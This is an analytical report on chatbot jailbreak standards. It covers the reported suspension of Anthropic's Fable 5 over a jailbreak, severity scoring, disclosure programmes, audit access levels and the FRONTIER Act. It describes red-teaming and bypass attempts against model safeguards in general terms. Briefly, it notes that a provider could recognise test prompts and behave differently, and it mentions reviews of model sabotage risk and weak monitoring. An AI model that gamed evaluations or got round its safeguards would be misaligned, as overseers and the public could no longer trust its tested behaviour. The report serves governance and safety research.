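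Five turns may also be too few, since each further turn gives the attacker another try. Turns build on each other, so nobody can calculate the success rate for a long conversation from the rate for a single message. A certifier could report the success rate after one, five, 20 and 50 turns, so buyers could see whether a chatbot keeps resisting attacks or just takes longer to fail.

An attacker's patience also includes how much time and how many accounts they can use. GAO's testers had up to 12 hours, and a suspension did not have to end the attempt. Suspension is a strong defence if a standard gives the attacker only one account, but mostly a delay if it allows ten.

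The tester's skill is harder to specify. GAO notes that the time needed for a jailbreak can vary with the topic and the user's experience, and FAR.AI's expert-chosen attacks did far better than its random ones on the weaker models. A standard could define more than one type of attacker. The bookshop might require that a customer with no experience can't get an ending in an hour, and that a professional tester with three accounts can't get one in 12 hours. It would have to set these limits before the test, because testers who are allowed to continue until something works will eventually report a success against almost any chatbot.

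## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its public release, citing a jailbreak. It was the first time the government had forced a company to take an AI model offline. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no written standard to settle the question.

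### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that would use it for defence.

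Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

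On Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

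According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick when he realised that the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. They dealt with the Commerce Department's CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office. The same official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, so the company made further changes.

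On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) describes the terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

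Anthropic also trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which then go to the less capable Opus 4.8. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, so its clean result applies to the model with this classifier, not to the version Amazon tested.

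None of the published terms required a particular level of jailbreak resistance. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a technology reaches people who should not have it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which suggests that knowing who the customers were mattered at least as much as jailbreak resistance.

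### Anthropic's case

Anthropic published its objections on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen a demonstration of the technique that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones hard to find, and catch successful attacks through monitoring. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

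Anthropic's later tests support the claim about other models. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic lists could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

Few people can check this, because Amazon's report is not public. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read it at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it helped with related requests that Moussouris considers ordinary defensive work. She doesn't accept that this was a bypass. Anthropic chose her to read the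 report, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, which gave her some reason to be careful about siding with the company.

The statement of 12 June did not mention "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate how a flaw can be exploited, although Amazon's concerns centred on them, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Defenders write these programs to check that a repair works, but attackers can turn them into weapons. In a list published after the suspension, Anthropic classed exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. Because Anthropic meant to prevent this type of output, its description of the jailbreak as minor depends on the fact that other models could do the same thing.

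### The government's case

Officials did not publish their evidence, but a good argument for the suspension can start from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was the same model, so the public's protection depended entirely on the safeguards, and Amazon got past them within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, cites Fable 5's model card, which reports that before the launch AISI had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer, agentic tasks within days.

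Nobody could know on 12 June how much further an attacker might take Amazon's technique. The demonstration involved minor flaws partly because the researchers had chosen code with known or planted flaws, so it doesn't show what an attacker would find in a bank's software.

The government could also turn the model back on, but nobody could undo a successful attack on the power grid. On this reasoning, suspension is worthwhile if

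p × L > C,

where p is the chance that attackers could extend the jailbreak to dangerous capabilities, L is the extra damage they would do before a repair, and C is the cost of the suspension. If L were $10 billion and C $200 million, to invent some figures, a 2% chance would be enough. Waiting might also reduce L. An official told Axios, for *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, possibly within a few weeks.

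But C has to include the harm to defenders who lost the tool, and L should count only damage that attackers couldn't do with another model. If Anthropic's comparison is right and the technique couldn't be extended, L is close to zero and the argument fails. The dispute therefore depends on what the jailbroken model could do that others couldn't, and the government published nothing on this. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the claim that the workaround unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Moussouris's account of the report doesn't support this claim, though officials may have had further evidence from the five other companies.

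Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak not serious and refused to fix it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that it had refused. If Sacks is right, the government had a reason to act regardless of how severe the jailbreak was, because a provider that won't fix a small flaw may not fix a large one either.

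The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the suspension, since it doesn't explain why the order included Mythos 5. Albergotti's source said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. The case is therefore a poor guide to what the government would do about a jailbreak alone.

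The government's technical verdict is also hard to establish. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could still have rejected the first repairs, because strong safeguards can have a specific weakness. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the praise and an unnamed official's word for the rejection. Days after the executive order of 2 June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

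### Three rules for the same jailbreak

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick on 18 June what standards and evidentiary thresholds he had applied, whether other public models had the same capability, and what criteria would have to be met to restore access. A government could have written at least three different rules in advance.

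A rule could require suspending a model after any jailbreak, only after a universal jailbreak, or only after a jailbreak that gives attackers a capability they can't get from other available models. Suppose a customer tricks a bookshop's chatbot into revealing the ending of one novel, and the trick works for no other book. The shop must switch the chatbot off under the any-jailbreak rule, but not under the universal-jailbreak rule. Under the added-capability rule, the shop can leave it on if reviewers have already revealed the ending, but must switch it off if the novel comes out next month and nobody else knows the ending.

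The table shows how the rules apply to Fable 5, under each side's account of the facts, and to GPT-5.5. CNAS reports that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing.

| Suspend the model after | Fable 5, by Anthropic's account | Fable 5, by officials' account | GPT-5.5 in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any jailbreak | Suspend | Suspend | Suspend |
| A universal jailbreak | Keep online | Suspend | Suspend |
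| A jailbreak that adds capability | Keep online | Suspend | Depends on what other models could do |

The any-jailbreak rule makes the factual dispute irrelevant, but it would also remove almost every chatbot from the market, since AISI had broken every system it tested up to late 2025. The rule is also hard to apply. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests it considered harmless, as a safety margin, so a user could get past a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. If such cases count as jailbreaks, a provider could reduce its number of jailbreaks by blocking fewer requests.

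The universal rule oddly implies that, by Anthropic's account, GPT-5.5 should have gone offline and Fable 5 should have stayed online. It also does not cover a narrow jailbreak that does great damage, such as one used to find a single unknown flaw in banking software. Its outcome also depends on how hard people have looked for jailbreaks.

The government's actual rule seems to have been different from all three. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. So the government would tolerate jailbreaks of weaker models but hardly any of stronger ones. This is sensible, and Amodei said in November that more capable models need better classifiers. But Anthropic could hardly have designed Fable 5 to meet a rule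 that officials explained after the shutdown. The rule also doesn't define how minor a jailbreak of a Mythos-level model must be for the government to leave the model online.

### Scoring severity

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, comes closest to the added-capability rule. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by adding up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of turning it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 without further scoring. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably get a 0. That would be convenient for Anthropic, whose model was taken offline over this jailbreak, though Amazon's involvement makes the scale less one-sided.

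The scale rates a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before any other tool could detect it would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

This makes sense as a measure of added risk, but it makes the standard for a careful company depend on how careless ones behave. If somebody releases an equally capable model without safeguards, jailbreaks rated severe the day before drop to a rating of zero, although the public is no safer. A certificate based on such a scale would need to name the comparison models and the date.

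CNAS proposes rating a jailbreak's universality, the danger of what it unlocks, how many people can obtain it, and its depth, meaning whether it works for a single message, a conversation or a long agentic task. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, although Cisco's results show how much it can matter. CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. Doing so in June would have tested Anthropic's main factual claim independently, perhaps before the shutdown. The proposal lists responses ranging from patching to identity checks to cutting off access, but doesn't specify which rating should lead to which response.

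### How people report jailbreaks

Amazon could report the jailbreak to Anthropic directly, and its chief executive could reach the Treasury Secretary the same day. Independent researchers have far fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then graded each report by criteria the researcher couldn't see, and could prevent publication even after fixing the flaw. It was also unclear whether researchers could warn another company whose chatbot had the same flaw.

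Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either had no disclosure programme or excluded jailbreaks from it. Google referred people to the feedback buttons in its product, which don't let users describe a method and don't confirm that anyone has read the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

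Reporting can also be risky for the researcher. Trying to get harmful answers breaks the providers' usage policies, so reporting a jailbreak can mean admitting to a violation. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. To be useful to chatbot testers, a safe harbour would also have to rule out account bans, since losing the account ends the research.

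Companies have a legal reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered, since a record that they knew about a jailbreak might help someone sue them for negligence later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer this as a possible explanation for the silence and don't show that it caused any particular case. The suspension of Fable 5 may have added another reason, since a report can now get a product suspended for weeks.

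The suspension did lead to one improvement. Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can use without a non-disclosure agreement. It doesn't pay researchers, but they may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. Anthropic kept its stricter rules for weapons jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference is due more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk.

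### The comparison with software flaws

They want AI companies to copy the software industry's practice, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, keeps it secret for a few months while the company fixes it, and then publishes. If a flaw affects several companies, a neutral body can coordinate the fixes. CERT/CC, at the Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

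A neutral body would help with jailbreaks too, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' chatbots, and because companies now grade reports about their own products. The secrecy period could often be shorter than for software, since the provider of a hosted chatbot can change it for everybody at once, while a software company has to wait for its customers to install an update.

The comparison works less well for repairs. A programmer can usually correct the faulty lines without changing the rest of the program. A jailbreak is one example of a larger family, and blocking the family can also block legitimate work. Moussouris argues that nobody could remove the behaviour Amazon found without making the model worse at fixing bugs, and the extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier are some evidence for this. Google gives the difficulty of repair as its reason for not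 running a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

Confirming a fix is also harder. A software flaw usually either can be exploited or can't, but a block rate of "over 99%" still leaves room for an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help a cyberattacker, but a coordinator would have to check that claim as well as the percentage.

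Publication is the hardest part of software flaw disclosure to copy for jailbreaks. After a software flaw is fixed, researchers can normally publish the full details, and others can check their work. But a report on a weapons jailbreak contains the dangerous answer, which is still dangerous after the provider has blocked the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore let researchers publish only a general description, while the coordinator releases statistics on the number of jailbreaks in each model, their severity and how long the repairs took. A buyer could use these figures to compare providers, but would have to trust the coordinator's grading because the evidence would stay secret.

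## A proposal for auditing with access to non-public information

Neither Amazon's report on Fable 5 nor the government's evidence is public, so outsiders can't judge how serious the jailbreak was. An independent auditor could examine such material in confidence and publish only the conclusions. Researchers disagree about how much an auditor has to see for those conclusions to be worth anything.

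### The dispute over black-box access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor with only black-box access can't be thorough. The auditor can't try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also can't study a chatbot's filters separately from its model. A company that knows the test can correct the chatbot's answers to the test questions and leave the underlying flaw in place. Auditors also learn little from black-box tests about the cause of a failure, so the company may just train the chatbot on the examples they found.

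White-box access means an auditor can access the model's weights and activations and retrain it. The auditor can use the weights to calculate attacks. They can also alter the activations directly, which may expose failures for which nobody has found a prompt yet. A little extra training can show whether a model that refuses dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, their term for access to documents such as source code, training details and the results of internal tests. These documents show where the company has already looked for problems and which shortcuts it took. Technical help from the company matters too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, audited one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic later wrote that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's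 approach.

Black-box access is often enough to show that a chatbot can be jailbroken. Real attackers have only this access, and AISI's automated search used it to find universal jailbreaks. Black-box access is much less useful for showing that a chatbot resists jailbreaks, because an auditor who finds none may have run out of ideas. A failed white-box attack is better evidence of resistance, since the auditor had an advantage that outsiders lack, but a successful white-box attack is harder to interpret because outsiders may be unable to reproduce it.

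In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the trained model, which is the weakest form of access to it. A company could instead disclose its training data, its training procedure or the model's architecture, but the same data and procedure can produce models that behave very differently, so only the trained model shows how the system will behave. An auditor who had only documents and couldn't query the chatbot couldn't tell whether it can be jailbroken.

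Cen and Alur also see advantages in black-box access. It reveals few trade secrets and lets auditors test situations that haven't come up yet. The same test takes few resources to repeat, works on different companies' systems, and still works after a company redesigns its model. They add that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is too optimistic, because a provider could recognise test prompts and treat them differently. Cen and Alur list protection against such manipulation as future work.

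Both papers hold that the right access depends on what the audit is for. Cen and Alur say that black-box access isn't sufficient for every purpose, because it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They cite Casper and colleagues' point that deeper access can help more with repairs.

Beyond the minimum, Casper and colleagues want auditors to get deeper access whenever people want more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because nobody can run audits on a large scale and also tailor them to every system. Part of this disagreement probably comes from Cen and Alur's main example, a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. In those audits, the auditor estimates average rates, and sampling works well for that, but a jailbreak auditor looks for the worst case, which a sample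 can easily miss.

### The burden of proof

Cen and Alur describe an audit as a statistical test. Let g be the amount by which a system exceeds a permitted limit, so that the system complies if g ≤ 0. The auditor can presume that it complies and look for evidence that g > 0, or presume that it doesn't and require evidence that g ≤ 0.

Suppose a standard allows jailbreaks to succeed on the bookshop's chatbot at most 5% of the time. The auditor tries 100 jailbreaks and two succeed. If the auditor presumes compliance, the chatbot passes, because nothing suggests a rate above 5%. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the chatbot fails on the same evidence. A chatbot with a true rate of 5% would do this well by luck about 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck at the usual 5% significance level. If four of 200 jailbreaks had succeeded, that figure would be less than 3% and the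 chatbot would pass even under this presumption.

The presumption therefore affects how willingly a company cooperates. A bookshop benefits from allowing more tests if it has to prove compliance, but from allowing as few as possible if the auditor presumes it compliant. Cen and Alur see the second problem in the New York law, which requires "statistically significant" audits without saying which presumption applies. For a jailbreak certificate, it seems better to put the burden of proof on the provider, which holds most of the evidence.

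### What the auditors would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for deeper access. It defines an audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor checks whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. Without the standards, a company that claims almost nothing would pass easily. Casper is one of the 48 authors. Several others work at organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that test AI systems and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

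Auditors would see the model with and without safeguards and, at higher levels, its weights and activations. They would also read system logs, incident reports, internal risk assessments and minutes of decisions, and interview staff.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, the tested chatbot may be secure while a preview version for business partners has weaker filters. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters, however well these work in the app.

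### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit's result.

| Level | Scope | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Usually a few weeks | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | No glaring problems, provided that the company's statements are true |
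| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Months | Some of the model's internal data; removable safeguards; samples of logs; incident records; interviews across departments | Can detect negligence and selective reporting in the areas examined, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All company activities | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Very likely correct; can detect most concealment |
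| AAL-4, very high | All company activities, with independent checks of hardware and records | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Holds up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect secrets. With large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they call both dates uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

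They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. An auditor with this kind of access can also publish criticism. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February 2026 report, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

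In October 2026 METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was about misaligned behaviour by the models, not jailbreaks, but someone who read only the public report could have formed too favourable a view.

### Testing with and without safeguards

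Even at AAL-1, an auditor can switch off the filters that block inputs and outputs. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which accompanies the position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), explains why a model should be tested both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them shows how much harm the model could do if somebody got past them, and testing with them shows how hard they are to get past.

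Suppose the bookshop's chatbot has learned the endings of only three of the 20 novels in a test. A jailbreak makes it reveal those three and invent the rest. The measured success rate is 15%, which looks like decent resistance, although the jailbreak extracted every ending the chatbot had learned. If the shop then installs a model that has learned all 20 endings and keeps the same safeguards, the same jailbreak may reveal all 20. An auditor who had also tested the chatbot without safeguards would have known that the success rate was low because the chatbot had not learned the other 17 endings.

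FAR.AI illustrated the point with models from 2024. On a test of weapons-related chemistry knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of questions correctly. When FAR.AI turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with less than 15%, a difference the knowledge test alone would not have shown. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with less than 15%, but answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. A refusal test alone would have made it look much like o1, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would probably have revealed more than one of Gemini.

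FAR.AI calls this work a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used questions mild enough for the ordinary models to answer. Company reports at the time couldn't supply the missing results. OpenAI had published tests of o1 both with and without safeguards, but Anthropic had reported only tests without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. FAR.AI wants companies to publish both kinds of test, including how well the safeguards resist attack, and to give government institutes access to models without safeguards.

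### One claim at four levels

Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot has no universal jailbreak for biological weapons. No test could prove this, but an auditor could check the narrower claim that the provider knows of no such jailbreak and that skilled testers didn't find one within a stated number of hours. Brundage and colleagues don't work through this example, but their descriptions of the levels imply what an auditor would do.

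At AAL-1, the auditor would ask for the provider's definition of a universal jailbreak, an overview of the safeguards, and API access with the filters on and off. With the filters off, the testers could see how much biological help the model can give and compare its answers with those they get by jailbreaking the filtered version. If the unfiltered model still refused many requests, the auditor would also need a "helpful-only" version, which the provider has not trained to refuse.

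Five testers working 40 hours a week for three weeks would put in 600 hours. If they found no universal jailbreak, the formula used earlier for Anthropic's bounty would imply with 95% confidence that such testers need at least about 200 hours on average to find one. That would be a strong result compared with the seven hours AISI needed for one system in 2025. But the auditor would largely have to trust the provider's claim that customers get the version the testers attacked.

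At AAL-2, the auditor would check that. Five testers working for 16 weeks would also raise the limit from 200 hours to almost 1,100. The provider's own records could matter more than the extra hours. For instance, the universal jailbreaks that experts found outside Anthropic's bounty appeared only in a footnote. If a provider left such a finding out, an auditor who saw only the bounty results would reach the wrong conclusion. The auditor should therefore ask for all accepted and rejected jailbreak reports, rerun some internal tests, and interview the people who decide which reports count.

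An AAL-3 auditor could use the model and filter weights to compute attacks, and could test versions available only to partners or employees. Continuous monitoring would show when the provider changed a filter, and the finding would then lapse until someone repeated the tests. The auditor could then say that the company very probably knew of no universal jailbreak in any of its systems, and that testers with every technical advantage had found none.

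At AAL-4, the auditor would also try to rule out deliberate deception, such as a provider hiding a jailbreak report or giving the auditors' accounts stricter filters than everyone else's. Several independent teams would compare tamper-evident records with what they find in short-notice inspections. This would make known jailbreaks much harder to hide but would reveal little more about unknown ones. For this claim, the move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably adds the most, because selective reporting and mismatched versions seem more likely than elaborate fraud.

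Deep access can also undermine a test of account enforcement. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors need generous usage limits to test a model, but if the provider has promised not to suspend them, they can't learn how quickly it suspends attackers. They would also need ordinary accounts that the provider can't recognise, like those GAO used. To make this possible, Brundage and colleagues call for safe harbours that also protect against account bans.

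### Leaks, payment and staff

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets, and leaked model weights would also endanger the public. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work without taking anything away. They can send their tests to the company's servers through a special API or work in a secure room on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Companies also trust their own employees with the same secrets, even though competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

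This answers the objection for small teams working on site, but remote access is less mature. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an API that is both secure and flexible enough, since some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and AISI used protected hardware to keep the model secret from the testers and the tests secret from the company, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission. Auditors could plant distinctive text in their questions, which might later show whether a company broke that promise.

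Auditors' financial incentives are a harder problem. Casper and colleagues warn that companies may choose lenient auditors, which pushes other auditors to become lenient too. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing the company and another $27 million for advising it. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, require auditors to disclose financial ties, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit.

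Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms not to depend too heavily on any one client. In other industries, the usual limit is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five equally large AI companies would get 20% from each, so they suggest that AI may need a higher limit. A higher limit would weaken the protection when auditors have few clients and depend most on each one. Insurers, a fund run by regulators or an industry levy could pay auditors instead, but there is little evidence on how well these work, and the paper recommends none of them.

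Independent funding wouldn't solve the whole problem, because auditors also depend on companies for access. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that an auditor can still be frank. But Anthropic had agreed to the review, and where no law requires an audit, a company that dislikes criticism can deny the auditor further access.

There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time for this kind of work. METR had 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and AISI had more than 100 technical staff. An audit of biological jailbreaks needs biologists as well as people who know how to attack chatbots. The paper proposes that a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, that academics train as part-time auditors, and that accreditation set minimum skills for each role.

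Aviation shows the danger of expanding auditing too quickly or leaving it to the companies being audited. The US aviation regulator lacked the expertise to understand a flawed control system on Boeing's 737 MAX and classified it as low-risk. Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Two crashes killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues want regular public reports on how many competent auditors exist, so that governments and insurers don't demand more audits than those auditors can do properly.

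### False reassurance

A bad audit can be worse than none. Casper and colleagues warn that it can lead the public and regulators to trust a system without good reason, and let a company look responsible without investing in safety. Even a good audit can lead people to trust a system too much. Financial auditors, for example, promise only reasonable assurance, but many people believe an audit guarantees that there is no fraud.

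Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its level, what the auditor left out and why, and what would cause its findings to lapse. They also want a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw their credentials if necessary, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees financial auditors in the United States. That board has repeatedly found auditors completing checklists instead of looking for deeper problems, so inspection helps but doesn't guarantee good work.

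The levels could mislead buyers because they describe how sure the auditor is, not how safe the chatbot is. A bookshop owner who sees "AAL-3" on a chatbot's website may take it as a safety grade. But as Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A certificate would also need a pass mark, such as the minimum number of hours that finding a universal jailbreak must take. The levels don't supply one, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for auditing frontier AI.

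## The FRONTIER Act and the laws around it

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic agreed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9925, would take that choice away from the largest AI companies by requiring them to hire a government-licensed auditor, called an Independent Verification Organization (IVO), and show it non-public information. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

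The bill would give several people the power to set a level of resistance to jailbreaks, but no clause sets one, and the word "jailbreak" doesn't appear in the bill.

### Which companies and which harms

The bill applies to companies that have trained a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. A company's duties grow with its size, measured over the previous three years.

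| Tier | Size | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an IVO for continuous assessment |

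The bookshop did not train a model, so the bill would put no duties on it. The bill would apply to the company whose model the bookshop's chatbot uses.

Nearly everything in the bill concerns "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill also lists the kinds of incident that count. The one relevant to jailbreaks is help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The others involve a model that commits crimes without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

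The bill's list of weapons does not include conventional bombs or physical attacks on the electrical grid, GAO's two scenarios from the spring of 2026. A chatbot could therefore help plan either attack without creating a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is broader on this point because it covers explosives.

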